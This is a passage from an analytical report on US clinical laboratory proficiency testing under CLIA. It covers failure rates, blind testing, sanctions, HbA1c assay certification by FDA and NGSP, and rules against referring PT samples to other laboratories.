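The failure rates make the difference in accuracy look larger than it probably was. A laboratory normally fails an event only if it misses at least two of five samples, so a small increase in missed samples causes a large increase in failed events. If every laboratory in a group were equally good and its errors were independent, a 3 percent failure rate would mean missing about 6 percent of samples, and an 11 percent failure rate about 12 percent. On these assumptions, offices missed samples at only about twice the rate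 of hospitals, although they failed events at nearly four times the rate.

CDC suggested that the offices may have lacked expertise in laboratory practice or experience with PT. Its figures can't distinguish the two. They also leave out laboratories whose scores went to a private accreditation organization. Accredited laboratories had tended to score better in CAP's surveys, so the gap between hospitals and offices may have been wider than CDC's figures show.

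CDC did not divide its figures by state, though a comparison between states might have separated the effect of regulation from the effect of being a small office. Before 1988, California, Idaho and Pennsylvania had laws that covered most office laboratories, and the great majority of states did not. If regulation improves laboratories, offices in those three states should have done better in 1994 than offices elsewhere.

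### Ten years of falling failure rates

The American Proficiency Institute is a PT provider that mainly serves doctors' offices, clinics and hospitals with fewer than 200 beds. *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States*, by the institute's president (Edson, 2005), compares its subscribers' failure rates in 1994 and 2004. In the culture tests listed here, the sample contained a microbe that the laboratory had to find.

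| Test | Failed in 1994 | Failed in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Urine culture | 35% | 7.3% |
| Gonorrhoea culture | over 23% | 6% |
| Throat culture | nearly 15% | under 3% |
| Strep A antigen | 10% | nearly 1% |
| Cholesterol | nearly 19% | 3.2% |

Edson found similar improvements for glucose, sodium, potassium, haemoglobin and several other tests. His company sells PT and has an interest in showing that it works, but according to Peterson and colleagues, an unpublished CDC review of scores from 1994 to 2005 also found improvement for most analytes.

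The size of the fall depends partly on how bad the first year was. The cholesterol failure rate that year, nearly 19 percent, was higher than any rate CDC found in doctors' offices for its ten common tests. These subscribers may have been unusually weak in 1994 or unusually new to PT, and either would have left them more room to improve.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed PT scores across the country and concluded that quality at hospital laboratories had not improved in recent years. *The Quality of Proficiency Testing* (Westgard 2008) quotes its findings at length. The share of all laboratories with no PT failures rose from about 88 percent in 1998 to about 93 percent in 2003, which CMS presented as a sign of better quality. But this average masked a decline among laboratories inspected by CAP, most of them in hospitals,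 where the share with failures rose from 4.1 percent in 1999 to 6.8 percent in 2003. That share is an imperfect measure of quality, because it would also rise if hospitals took PT for more analytes.

Hoeltge, Phillips and colleagues (2005), in *Detection and correction of systematic laboratory problems*, examined a year of records, from 2002 to 2003, on about 6,300 CAP-accredited laboratories. An algorithm searched for clusters of failures over three or four events, and CAP sent the laboratories concerned 14,085 letters with advice on how to find the fault. In 1,304 cases (9.3 percent), the laboratory failed repeatedly after the first letter, and 119 of these had an unsatisfactory result at the next event. By the end of the third round of letters, CAP considered every systematic problem resolved.

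Those numbers are encouraging, but CAP wrote to every laboratory it flagged, so there was no comparison group that failed and received no letter. Some recovery would have happened anyway. CAP flags a laboratory after an unusually bad run, and the laboratory's next results will tend to be closer to its own average even if it changes nothing. For instance, the haemoglobin A1c laboratory with a 4 percent bias fails only about 7 percent of events, so it would have about a 93 percent chance of passing the next one even if it ignored the letter.

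Luck is a weaker explanation for the later drop from 1,304 to 119. A laboratory with a 6 percent bias fails 37 percent of events, so if all the laboratories in the 1,304 cases had been that poor, about 480 would have failed again. Many of the laboratories had probably fixed something. A few may have stopped performing the test, which would also end the failures.

### Rival explanations for the improvement

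CLIA applied nationwide, so researchers had no comparable group of laboratories that did not take part in PT but still had their accuracy measured. Peterson and colleagues, whose working group met in 2007, found no study that unequivocally demonstrated that PT reduces errors in patients' tests, but they had no doubt that experience with PT reduces PT failures. The failure rates could have fallen for several reasons other than fewer errors in patients' tests.

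Laboratories were already improving before 1994. In the CAP data published by Lawson and colleagues, laboratories without CAP accreditation gave unacceptable answers on 2.62 percent of chemistry samples in 1991, 2.19 percent in 1992 and 1.89 percent in 1993. Accredited laboratories fell from 1.36 to 0.80 percent over the same years. All of this came before the deadline for doctors' offices, and the fall from 1991 to 1992 came largely before September 1992, when the new PT rules took effect for laboratories already under federal regulation. Some laboratories may have been preparing for rules they knew were coming, so the early trend doesn't rule out an effect of the law, but not all of the decline after 1994 can be credited to compulsion.

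Better instruments and kits could account for much of that trend. Lawson and colleagues reproduce an analysis of a CAP program called EXCEL that followed the same laboratories over periods of up to seven years and tested separately for the effects of time and of experience with PT. Across four kinds of test and three overlapping periods, time had a statistically significant effect in all twelve comparisons, and experience in only five. Improved equipment would produce this pattern if it raised all laboratories' scores regardless of their experience with PT. But statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect, and PT may itself have encouraged better equipment, because laboratory managers use its results when they choose methods.

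Weak laboratories may also have stopped testing, which would lower the failure rate even if no laboratory improved. For example, if the same 190 of 1,000 laboratories always failed cholesterol, the failure rate would be 19 percent. It would fall to 3.2 percent if 163 of them, about one in six of all the laboratories, gave up the test.

Laboratories did leave routine PT on that scale. *A Review and Analysis of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendment of 1988* (Rivers, Dobalian and Germinario, 2005) reports that 68 percent of 157,607 laboratories in 1997 performed only waived tests or simple microscope examinations done by clinicians. By 2001 the share was 76 percent of 170,996. The number of laboratories doing other work, and therefore subject to routine PT, fell from about 50,400 to about 41,000. Westgard puts the number at 36,000 in 2008. Not all of the laboratories that left were poor,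 and a laboratory that fails once may have been unlucky, so departures are unlikely to explain the entire decline, but they could explain a substantial part of it.

A laboratory can leave PT and keep testing patients by replacing an analyser with a waived device, without grades or routine inspections. GAO warned that the lower failure rate in doctors' offices might be partly due to problem laboratories dropping out of the figures. CMS replied that the biggest improvements came before the recent growth in waived laboratories. GAO pointed out that the number of laboratories doing only waived tests or simple microscopy had already risen by about 26,600 from 1993 to 1998, and rose by another 33,700 by 2004. CMS also asserted that removing these laboratories from the data made no difference, but GAO said CMS provided no analysis when asked for one.

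Finally, laboratories may have become better at taking the test. They learn to fill in the forms, meet the deadlines and dissolve freeze-dried samples correctly. Peterson and colleagues list this familiarity among six reasons for falling failure rates, as they do better PT materials and report forms. They accept that neither necessarily improves patients' results. In the EXCEL program, laboratories missed 7.4 percent of routine chemistry samples in their first year and 5.6 percent in their fourth, and those with more than four years' experience missed 5.8 percent. A quick gain followed by a plateau is typical of learning a procedure, but it would also occur if laboratories fixed their most obvious faults first.

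There is also evidence that PT leads laboratories to correct faults. In one CAP study, laboratory directors investigated repeated unacceptable results and, in half of the investigations, found and corrected a technical problem, such as one with an instrument or method. Only 4.4 percent of the failures came from the format or materials of the survey. In another study of unsatisfactory performance, more than half of the laboratories had allowed larger errors in daily quality control than the manufacturer recommended. Peterson and colleagues, who report both findings, note that such a fault affects patient testing as well as PT results, so correcting it should improve both.

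Not every laboratory made those repairs quickly. Lawson and colleagues divided 5,017 laboratories into three groups each year according to their chemistry results. From 1992 to 1994, 5.1 percent were in the lowest group all three years, compared with the 0.8 percent expected if performance had been random. This persistence is good evidence that PT scores reflect something real about a laboratory. But about 250 laboratories stayed in the lowest group for three years despite receiving their scores after every event.

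PT probably caused some of the improvement, particularly in offices that had never compared their results with anyone else's, but how much is unknown. Peterson and colleagues recommended following the same hospitals and clinics for years and comparing their PT scores with errors in patients' tests. CMS's database was not enough to answer the question, partly because it did not record why a laboratory had failed. Westgard points out that the working group could only review existing studies, so it ended by calling for new research to fill the gaps.

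### Samples disguised as patients' specimens

Federal regulators assume that a laboratory's proficiency testing score predicts how well it tests patients. Peterson and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested", though some researchers have examined parts of it.

Lawson and colleagues compared PT results with internal quality control, in which a laboratory repeatedly measures a control sample as part of its routine work. The rank correlation for bias, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 for glucose and 0.42 for potassium. For total error, it was between 0.42 and 0.55 for three of the four analytes and not significant for the fourth, phosphorus. Some laboratories therefore look weak on both measures, but many rank differently on the two. Both measures use samples that staff can recognize as controls. *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* supports its claim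 that PT may reflect routine accuracy by citing Jenny and Jackson's 1993 comparison with patients' results, which covered only one drug, theophylline.

A more direct method is to send a laboratory the same material twice, once as an announced PT sample and once disguised as a patient's specimen (blind PT). Staff can give special care only to a sample they recognize.

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, compared how up to 42 certified laboratories performed on open and disguised proficiency testing (PT) samples. The samples came from as many as 72 batches of blood that the New York and Wisconsin state laboratories had prepared for PT. The laboratories received the material both openly as PT and disguised as routine specimens. Federal rules counted a result as correct if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent of the target,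 whichever was greater. The laboratories gave unacceptable results on 4.5 percent of the open samples and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones.

In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories had a statistically significant difference between their open and blind results. Seven of the 22 passed on the open samples but fell below the 80 percent pass mark on the blind ones. Two of those seven had discrepancies large enough to prompt further investigation.

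Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories made special efforts with open samples, but that in most cases the difference was clinically insignificant and unlikely to change a laboratory's PT standing. That is a mild reading of the results, since nearly a third of the laboratories would have failed if graded on the disguised samples. A laboratory that missed samples at the average rate, with independent errors, would fail about 2 percent of five-sample events with open samples and about 22 percent with disguised ones.

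Special care may explain only part of the gap. A disguised sample goes through the same steps as a patient's specimen, such as ordering, labelling and reporting, and a mistake at any of them can produce a wrong answer. Open PT skips some of these steps. Patients' results are subject to the same mistakes, so the blind rate is still the better estimate for the results doctors receive.

CDC had reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes surveys in which CDC sent carefully measured samples through the usual channels for patients' specimens. The surveys showed that laboratories that did well in mailed PT did not necessarily do well on routine work. CDC also sent trained staff, or extra samples followed by telephone advice, to laboratories that had failed mailed PT. Both methods could be very effective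 at locating the source of an error. Mailed PT was therefore useful for identifying laboratories with problems, but a pass was much weaker evidence that routine work was sound.

Urine drug testing showed the same pattern. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, recruited 50 commercial laboratories and sent them urine samples, some drug-free and others with common drugs added at levels typical of casual use. The laboratories were less accurate on disguised samples than on those they knew were tests, and apparently missed more drugs. All 50 had volunteered, so they may have been better than average.

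These studies are few, and the two with published designs cover narrow fields, but their findings agree. The blood lead study appeared nine years after federal rules required laboratories to treat PT samples like patients' specimens, so the requirement probably did not end the special treatment. Some of the decline in failures from 1994 to 2004 could mean that more offices had learned to give PT samples extra attention, because all the scores from those years came from open samples.

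Blind PT is difficult to organize because someone has to invent a plausible patient, find a doctor or clinic willing to send the specimen, and keep the laboratory from recognizing the material as a test. Davis and colleagues had significant difficulty running their blind tests and comparing the results with those of open tests. Boone and colleagues still thought that doctors, laboratories and organizations that buy laboratory services should use blind surveys whenever they could manage the logistics. Parsons and colleagues proposed occasional blind samples as a deterrent, which would be cheaper than replacing open PT. A laboratory that knew any specimen might be a test would have less reason to treat labelled test samples differently.

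### How often the government imposed sanctions

Laboratories failed proficiency tests far more often than they were sanctioned. Even the best group in CDC's 1994 sample failed 3 percent of its events, so the 17,058 laboratories must have produced at least 36,000 unsatisfactory scores that year. Rivers and colleagues counted the entries from 1993 to 2001 in the Laboratory Registry, the government's annual list of sanctions. They found 22 in 1993 and a peak of 154 in 2000. The 152 entries for 2001 amount to about one for every 1,100 registered laboratories.

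A large difference is to be expected, since one failed event does not lead to a sanction and a first unsuccessful performance may result only in training. But the Registry count is very weak evidence about PT, because it also includes sanctions for fraud and other violations, and Rivers and colleagues did not separate PT failures from the rest. Fraud accounted for almost 16 percent of entries in 1996, just over 2 percent in 1997 and 8.5 percent in 2001.

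The rise in entries may not mean that laboratories were getting worse. From January 1998, state Medicaid agencies had instructions to refuse payment to any laboratory that billed for tests its certificate did not cover. Rivers and colleagues think the new billing checks probably made violators easier to find, including small laboratories that nobody routinely inspected.

Penalties also became milder. In 1995 and 1996, about 94 percent of sanctions were severe ones, such as revoking a certificate, cancelling Medicare payments or imprisonment. By 2001, about 35 percent were lighter measures, such as a fine, a plan of correction or a monitor. Rivers and colleagues suggest that laboratories had earned more lenient treatment by adopting compliance plans, which the HHS Inspector General began to encourage in 1997. This is a guess, because the Registry does not record which laboratories had such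 plans. Rivers and colleagues also report that CMS had come to prefer training and education to sanctions for PT failures, which is a simpler explanation for at least some of the change.

A penalty can influence laboratories even if the government seldom imposes it. Peterson and colleagues describe the need to meet CLIA's PT requirements as a prime motive for improvement. The case of Specialty Laboratories, a national company that served hospitals, shows how much a laboratory could lose by violating CLIA. California's inspectors visited the laboratory and found that it was using unlicensed staff. In 2002 CMS moved to revoke its certificate, cancelled its Medicare and Medicaid payments from 22 February and fined it $3,000 a day. The company appealed in April. Three months later CMS accepted that it had been in compliance as of 19 June, restored its right to bill and dropped the action against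 its certificate. The company paid $351,000, equal to 117 days of the daily fine.

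## How certification reached assay manufacturers, 1988 to 2019

CMS could fine Specialty Laboratories because the company held a CLIA certificate, but the manufacturers of its analysers and test kits did not need one to sell them.

Manufacturers of assays (the kits and methods that measure an analyte) still came under growing pressure over the next thirty years. FDA decided which kits they could sell, voluntary programs began to certify kits against reference methods, and CAP changed its grading so that a laboratory could fail proficiency testing because its kit was biased. All three eventually applied to one test, haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c).

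### FDA clearance and the value of a waiver

FDA regulates test kits as medical devices and sorts them into three classes, with the strictest requirements for class III. A kind of device that was not on sale before May 1976 starts in class III, and its manufacturer needs premarket approval. The manufacturer can file a notification known as a 510(k), and it avoids premarket approval if FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to a lower-class one already on the market.

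Equivalence is a comparison between two products, so if the older kit reads 4 percent too high, a new kit that agrees with it will too, unless FDA sets further conditions. Westgard (2001), in *CLIA QC Clearance Postponed Again & Again & Again & Again*, complained that kit labels described performance when everything was working properly, but not how often a kit went wrong or how a laboratory should check for that.

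A waiver could be very valuable to a manufacturer. CMS's *Questions and Answers* (2003) reports that more than 944 test systems had gained waived status since 1992. Over the same period, the share of laboratories performing only waived tests rose from about 30 percent to 55 percent. The program had 176,000 laboratories, so roughly 97,000 potential customers could not use a non-waived kit without taking on proficiency testing, inspections and staff standards.

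To win a waiver, a manufacturer had to make its kit simple and hard to misuse, which should help accuracy. However, in *Point of Care HbA1c in Clinical Practice*, Sacks, Kirkman and Little (2024) say that waived point-of-care devices, which staff use in the clinic, are less accurate than laboratory methods, and they list the absence of PT among the devices' disadvantages. Patients tested with these devices still controlled their blood sugar about as well, on average, as patients who had laboratory tests. Convenience may make up for some of the lost accuracy in monitoring, but Sacks and colleagues do not recommend the devices for diagnosis.

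### A quality-control review that never took effect

Section 493.1203 of the 1992 CLIA rules gave laboratories a choice about internal quality control, their routine measurement of control samples. A laboratory could meet all the federal quality-control requirements itself, or it could follow the manufacturer's instructions if FDA had cleared the product as meeting CLIA's general requirements. Manufacturers would have had a reason to send FDA evidence for their instructions, because a cleared kit would have meant less work for the customer.

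The government never put this into practice. HHS planned to begin in September 1994, then postponed the date in December 1994, May 1997, October 1998 and December 2000. In the meantime, laboratories using the affected tests worked under an interim standard, which included running at least two levels of control material on each day of testing. CMS and CDC's *Medicare, Medicaid, and CLIA Programs* (2003), the final rule on quality control, deleted the provision.

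CMS and CDC wrote that their experience inspecting laboratories had convinced them another FDA review would not help. CMS also cited cost, because FDA would have needed more staff and the laboratory fees that fund CLIA would have had to rise. CMS added that the review would duplicate its own checks on quality control. This last argument is weak because an inspector can see whether a laboratory ran two controls a day, while FDA would have examined whether two were enough for that instrument.

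Westgard, writing while the provision was still pending, blamed the manufacturers, arguing that they resisted the review because recommending more controls makes a product look more expensive and less reliable than its rivals. His evidence is thin, since the objections he quotes from the Federal Register come from unnamed "commenters". The fee problem is better documented. Under CLIA, laboratories would have had to pay for the government to supervise their suppliers.

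### Certificates for cholesterol and HbA1c

Voluntary certification made more progress. For cholesterol, CDC coordinates a network of reference laboratories that test patients' samples with both a manufacturer's method and a reference method. They certify the manufacturer's method if the results agree closely enough. The program for HbA1c works on the same principle.

HbA1c is haemoglobin with sugar attached, and its share of all haemoglobin reflects a patient's blood sugar over the previous eight to twelve weeks. The first assays came to market in 1978, according to Genzen and Sacks (2024), two members of CAP's chemistry committee. The assays were not yet in wide use when officials wrote the CLIA rules, so HbA1c did not become a regulated analyte. Demand rose quickly after 1993, when the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial linked HbA1c to the long-term complications of type 1 diabetes.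 Doctors could apply that finding only if a result of 7 percent from their own laboratory meant the same as 7 percent in the trial. In 1993, however, laboratories were reporting three different versions of the quantity, according to NGSP (2024), the minutes of a forum with manufacturers.

The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) began in 1996, aiming to make results comparable to the trial's. Its central laboratory still runs the trial's original method. Every month, ten secondary reference laboratories in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and China compare their results with its results on ten pooled blood samples. The spread between laboratories in the network stayed below 1.5 percent every month from May 2024 to May 2025, according to NGSP (2025).

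The trial's method is a convention, and a more exact chemical measurement gives a different number. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) has developed a more specific reference method, which reports HbA1c in millimoles per mole of haemoglobin. This equation converts its results to NGSP percentages:

NGSP = 0.0915 × IFCC + 2.15

A patient with an IFCC value of 48, or 4.8 percent of haemoglobin, therefore has an NGSP value of about 6.5 percent. The difference is harmless as long as it is stable and everyone uses the same scale. The older NGSP scale has the advantage of matching the evidence on complications. The networks compare samples twice a year and have found the equation stable since 2004.

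A manufacturer that wants a certificate contacts the network coordinator. NGSP's protocol says that the program then assigns a reference laboratory, taking into account the manufacturer's preference, the type of method and any conflict of interest. The two sides measure the same 40 patient samples. The instructions in NGSP (2024), an information packet for manufacturers, call for values spread as follows:

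| HbA1c | Samples |
|---|---|
| 5.0–6.0% | 8 |
| 6.0–7.0% | 12 |
| 7.0–8.5% | 12 |
| 8.5–10.0% | 8 |

Either the manufacturer or the reference laboratory can collect the samples. If the manufacturer ships them, it must not enclose its own results, and the samples must not contain haemoglobin variants, inherited forms of the protein that interfere with some assays. The manufacturer may measure the samples on its own premises. It measures each sample once and spreads the work over at least five days, while the reference laboratory measures each sample twice. Both send their data to the coordinator, so the reference laboratory, which receives the fee, does not decide who passes.

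Since January 2019, a method has passed if at least 36 of its 40 results are within 5 percent of the reference laboratory's averages. For a sample at 6.5 percent HbA1c, that means a result between about 6.2 and 6.8. The certificate lasts one year and applies to the reagent lots, calibrator lots and instrument the manufacturer used. A manufacturer must repeat the process every year to stay on NGSP's public list, and sooner if it makes a change large enough to require a new 510(k). The basic fee for one method was $3,500 until the end of 2024 and is now $4,500.

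NGSP cannot fine a manufacturer or halt sales. If a method fails, the manufacturer must find the cause, document the remedy, and explain how it will apply the remedy to the methods customers already have. A point-of-care device must then pass separately with each of three reagent lots. After a second failure, the manufacturer must wait a year before trying again.

### The odds of passing

Luck affects who passes. Let p be the chance that any one result falls within 5 percent of the reference value, and suppose the results are independent. The method passes if it has no more than four misses, so its chance of passing is

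P = Σ C(40, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(40 − k), summed from k = 0 to k = 4

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples miss.

| Results within 5% of the reference | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.9% |
| 97% | 99% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 80% | 8% |

Forty samples make certification a much more demanding test than a PT event. A mediocre method, with one result in ten outside the limit, fails certification about 37 percent of the time, but a laboratory with the same error rate fails a five-sample PT event only about 8 percent of the time. If the manufacturer tried again without changing anything that mattered, the method would have about an 86 percent chance of passing at least one of the two attempts. For a point-of-care device the figure would be about 72 percent, because all three lots have to pass the second time.

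NGSP used to accept larger errors. *Comparing analytic performance criteria* (Rohlfing, Parvin and colleagues, 2014) describes an older criterion under which the 95 percent confidence interval of a method's differences from NGSP had to lie within 0.75 percentage points of HbA1c. Westgard calculated in *The Quality of Diabetes Testing 2011* (2011) that this equals 10.7 percent of the value at an HbA1c of 7. The old criterion therefore allowed errors larger than the 0.5-point change between two tests that is supposed to make a doctor reconsider a patient's treatment.

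Rohlfing and colleagues calculated which combinations of bias and imprecision would pass various alternative criteria. They found that requiring 37 of 40 results to be within 7 percent came closest to the limit CAP was then using for laboratories, at least for a method with no bias. NGSP's steering committee recommended that criterion and reduced the 7 percent to 6 percent in 2014. NGSP's *Manufacturer Certification* (2015) still required 37 of 40 results to be within the limit.

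The 2019 change was smaller than it looks, because NGSP reduced the limit to 5 percent but also allowed a fourth miss. For an unbiased method with normally distributed errors, the largest standard deviation that gives it a 95 percent chance of passing fell from about 2.8 to about 2.6 percent.

### Laboratories that needed better kits

A manufacturer could do without a certificate as long as its customers kept passing PT. Grading by peer group made passing easy because it hid any bias that came from the kit. CAP graded HbA1c this way at first, and for a time even after it introduced whole-blood samples.

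In 2007 CAP began grading HbA1c results against target values from NGSP's network. A laboratory could now fail because of its kit, even if it had made no mistakes itself. CAP's *Educational Discussion* (2019) describes how the targets were set for one survey: nine reference laboratories each measured every specimen three times on each of two days, for a total of 54 measurements per target.

CAP started with an acceptance limit of 15 percent, at which 99 percent of laboratories passed. It reduced the limit to 12 percent in 2008, 10 percent in 2009, 8 percent in 2010, 7 percent in 2011 and 6 percent in 2014. CAP could do this because HbA1c was not yet a regulated analyte. A looser federal limit of 8 percent later caused a dispute.

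The lower error limits made a large difference to any laboratory using a biased kit. Suppose a kit reads 5 percent too high, the laboratory's results have a standard deviation of 2 percent, and passing requires at least four of five samples to be within the limit. The laboratory would almost never fail with a limit of 10 percent, but would fail about half the time with a limit of 6 percent. Better technique would not help much, because the kit's bias alone takes up 5 of the 6 percentage points allowed. The laboratory would need a different kit or a correction from the manufacturer.

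CAP's reports also made it easier to tell which kits were at fault, since they include graphs of how far each method's results are from the reference value. Genzen and Sacks say that this feedback has helped improve the standardization of HbA1c assays worldwide.

For a while, CAP may have tightened its limit faster than manufacturers could improve their methods. Westgard reached that conclusion after examining the methods used by 3,026 laboratories in the 2011 survey, when the limit was 7 percent. For each method, he calculated how many standard deviations fitted between its average result and the limit. The number was less than two for 66 percent of the laboratories, which means that more than 2 percent of their results could be expected to fall outside the limit.

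Most manufacturers seem to have caught up. In the first CAP survey of 2025, between 96.8 and 98.8 percent passed at the 6 percent limit. If those are shares of individual results, and errors are normally distributed around the target, the standard deviation was between 2.4 and 2.8 percent, close to the 2.5 to 2.8 percent that NGSP reports across all methods. The same calculation for 2007, when 99 percent passed at 15 percent, gives about 5.8 percent. The 2007 figure is rough, because many methods were probably biased at the time, but it suggests that the spread has fallen by around half.

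CAP's grading, NGSP's criteria and the technology all changed in the same years, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The improvement also varied by method. In the 2025 survey, the spread among laboratories using the same method ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 percent.

CAP seems to have achieved this without telling laboratories which kits to buy. Genzen and Sacks attribute the recommendation to use NGSP-certified assays to the American Diabetes Association and mention no CAP rule requiring it. The CAP inspection checklist item they describe concerns PT results. Under NGSP's protocol, a laboratory that uses an uncertified method must establish for itself that its results are traceable to the trial, and it can seek its own certificate on the same terms as a manufacturer.

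A laboratory that fails proficiency testing (PT) may keep using the same kit. David Sacks, who chairs NGSP's steering committee, told manufacturers in 2024 that most failures on CAP's survey came from transcription mistakes rather than errors in analysis. He also confirmed that a laboratory can switch to another approved PT provider and keep its CAP accreditation, according to NGSP. A laboratory with a biased kit could therefore look for a provider with easier grading.

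### A legal duty to standardize

In 2010 the American Diabetes Association recommended HbA1c for diagnosing diabetes as well as monitoring it. This made bias more dangerous, because a kit that read slightly high could lead a doctor to diagnose diabetes in a healthy person. Roche, a Swiss manufacturer, wanted to sell an HbA1c assay for diagnosis. FDA placed it in class III on 14 March 2013 because no equivalent device existed. Two weeks later Roche asked FDA to move it to class II, and FDA agreed on 23 May, on conditions that also apply to later devices of the same type.

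In *Classification of Hemoglobin A1c Test System* (2014), FDA wrote those conditions into the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 862.1373. The rule requires that an outside organization acceptable to FDA verify the device's standardization at the start and every year afterwards. FDA did not name NGSP, but a participant in the 2024 forum took the rule to mean that manufacturers must pass NGSP's test.

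The manufacturer must also submit its own evidence before it can sell the device:

- It must measure precision for at least 20 days, using three lots and three instruments where applicable.
- It must compare at least 120 blood samples with a standardized method and find little or no bias.
- The total error of single measurements must be no more than 6 percent.
- Common haemoglobin variants must cause little or no interference. If rarer variants do interfere, the label must carry a boxed warning.

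Innolitics' *SEKURE HbA1c Assay* (2018) reproduces FDA's summary of one application under this rule. Sekisui Diagnostics tested three reagent lots on three analysers for 20 days and compared 130 samples with another company's method. Changing the lot added 0.4 to 1.3 percent to the variation in whole-blood results on each analyser, small compared with the 6 percent allowed for total error. The application cited NGSP certification as evidence that the assay was traceable to the trial.

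The rule covers devices that help diagnose diabetes or identify people at risk, and manufacturers must comply with it when they file a new 510(k). It gave a private certificate legal force for those devices. If FDA accepts no other organization's verification, NGSP's one-year wait after a second failure could keep a new diagnostic device off the market.

### What the yearly certificate misses

FDA requires tests of several lots before a device goes on sale. For the yearly certificate, manufacturers generally use only one lot of reagents, Randie Little told the 2024 forum. Little, who co-founded NGSP and coordinated its network, said this was why NGSP advises laboratories to look at PT data as well as certificates when they choose a method. A year later, a participant asked whether criteria existed for variation between lots. Carla Siebelder, who coordinates the IFCC's HbA1c network, replied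 that this was the manufacturers' responsibility.

A manufacturer can be certified on one good lot and then sell a much worse one. Suppose the lot it submits has no bias and a standard deviation of 2 percent. About 99 percent of the results will be within 5 percent of the reference, and the lot is almost certain to pass. If the next lot has the same standard deviation but reads 3 percent too high, only 84 percent of its results will be within the limit, and its chance of passing would be about 22 percent. The certificate applies to the first lot, but the method stays on the public list for the rest of the year while customers use the second.

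Westgard cites a 2010 evaluation by Erna Lenters-Westra and Robbert Slingerland, which found that six of eight point-of-care instruments did not meet generally accepted performance criteria. He says that these devices satisfied NGSP's criteria but that their bias changed too much from lot to lot for them to be suitable for diagnosis or monitoring. He also objected that a manufacturer could choose the reference method most likely to agree with its own.

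Westgard wanted NGSP to tighten its limit to 7 percent, test at least two lots a year and compare methods with the average of several reference methods. NGSP has since set a tighter limit than he proposed, but its protocol still requires only one lot and one reference laboratory for a method that passes the first time. NGSP also does not monitor manufacturers between certificates. Its *Obtaining Certification* contrasts this with the top grade of laboratory certificate, whose holders must measure ten more samples every quarter.

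PT against a reference value can fill some of the gap. A laboratory using the lot that reads 3 percent too high, with the same 2 percent standard deviation, would fail only about 4 percent of events at CAP's 6 percent limit. But if 100 such laboratories measured the same sample, their average would have a standard error of only 0.2 percent, making a 3 percent bias obvious. The combined results can therefore identify a bad lot that few laboratories' individual grades would reveal, if enough laboratories are using it at the same time. This check is largely missing for waived devices. In 2025, only about 400 laboratories took CAP's survey for waived HbA1c assays, compared with more than 2,500 in its main survey.

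The best way to check a certificate is to have someone other than the manufacturer examine the device. In *Challenges in Hb A1c Point-of-Care Testing* (2025), Lenters-Westra, Singh and colleagues tested 19 point-of-care devices, most of which they bought independently. Emma English, one of the researchers, presented the findings at NGSP's forum that July. Only five devices met both the NGSP and the IFCC criteria against at least one reference laboratory. Another five met only the IFCC criteria. Imprecision reached 15 percent in some devices, and some gave wrong results for patients with haemoglobin variants.

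Nine of the 19 devices in the study did not meet the IFCC criteria, whereas only 2 of 243 methods failed to meet them in the IFCC's own certification program in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the program also includes large laboratory instruments, which tend to be more accurate. The study also doesn't measure how often certified devices fail, since a device can be sold without a certificate. Still, the choice of devices probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference. Manufacturers maintain the instrument before a certification test and choose which lot to submit, while clinics have to use whichever lot they receive.

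The World Health Organization's prequalification program assesses products for use in places with limited resources. The WHO had planned to include independent laboratory evaluations of point-of-care HbA1c devices, but it waived them to streamline the process. The remaining checks were a review of the manufacturer's documents and labelling and a factory inspection. English told the 2024 forum that independent evaluations were probably the only way to identify some poorly performing devices, and that her committee would push to reinstate them.

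## Sample referral and oversight of accreditors, 2004 to 2016

A poor laboratory can pass proficiency testing by getting its answers from a better one, and a private accreditor can approve a laboratory that gives patients unreliable results. Both weaknesses caused public disputes between 2004 and 2016.

Sending PT samples to another laboratory for analysis is called PT referral. In 1988 the U.S. Congress required HHS to revoke, for at least one year, the certificate of any laboratory that did this intentionally. Revocation led to the usual two-year ban on owners and operators, and CMS believed it could not impose a lighter sanction.

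The government seldom imposed this penalty. *Laboratory sanctions for proficiency testing sample referral and result communication* (2009) reports that, according to the Laboratory Registry, 78 laboratories lost all or part of their certificate for referring samples or sharing results from 1993 to 2006. An average of 45,983 laboratories had to take PT in those years, so about one in 8,000 was penalized each year. The true rate of referral was probably higher, because the count includes only the cases officials discovered and punished.

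### How routine practice became a violation

Many laboratories do only the first part of a test. For example, a small hospital may screen for HIV and send any positive specimen to a larger laboratory for a confirmatory test called a Western blot. The law required laboratories to treat PT samples like patients' specimens, so an employee who followed the usual routine might send a positive PT sample to the larger laboratory too.

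CMS says that a laboratory should treat a PT sample like a patient's specimen until the point where it would send the specimen to another laboratory. It should then mark the PT form "Would refer" or "Test not performed". The ban on referral also covers tests that several laboratories complete together. In one CMS example, one laboratory separates the proteins in a specimen and another measures the total protein.

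Some laboratories had objected to this distinction when HHS wrote the 1992 rules, asking to refer PT samples whenever they would refer a patient's specimen. HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Victor Valley Community Hospital/Clinical Laboratory and Tomasz Pawlowski, M.D.* (2010) recounts why the government refused. PT was supposed to measure each laboratory's own work, and if some referrals were legal, a laboratory that received a PT sample from another laboratory would not know whether to report it. One section of the 1992 rules limited revocation to laboratories that submitted another laboratory's results as their own, but it conflicted with a second section, and HHS removed the limit in January 1993.

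Hospital mergers also made it easier to break the referral rule unintentionally, because two laboratories in the same hospital group count as separate if they have separate CLIA certificates. *Hard line may soften in PT referral cases* (Lusky, 2009) describes a hospital system in which someone entered PT results into a shared computer system where other laboratories could see them. In another case, a laboratory director sent difficult PT specimens to a pathologist who had always helped with such cases. Because the pathologist had since retired and become an independent contractor, CMS treated this as referral, revoked the certificate and barred the director from running a laboratory for two years.

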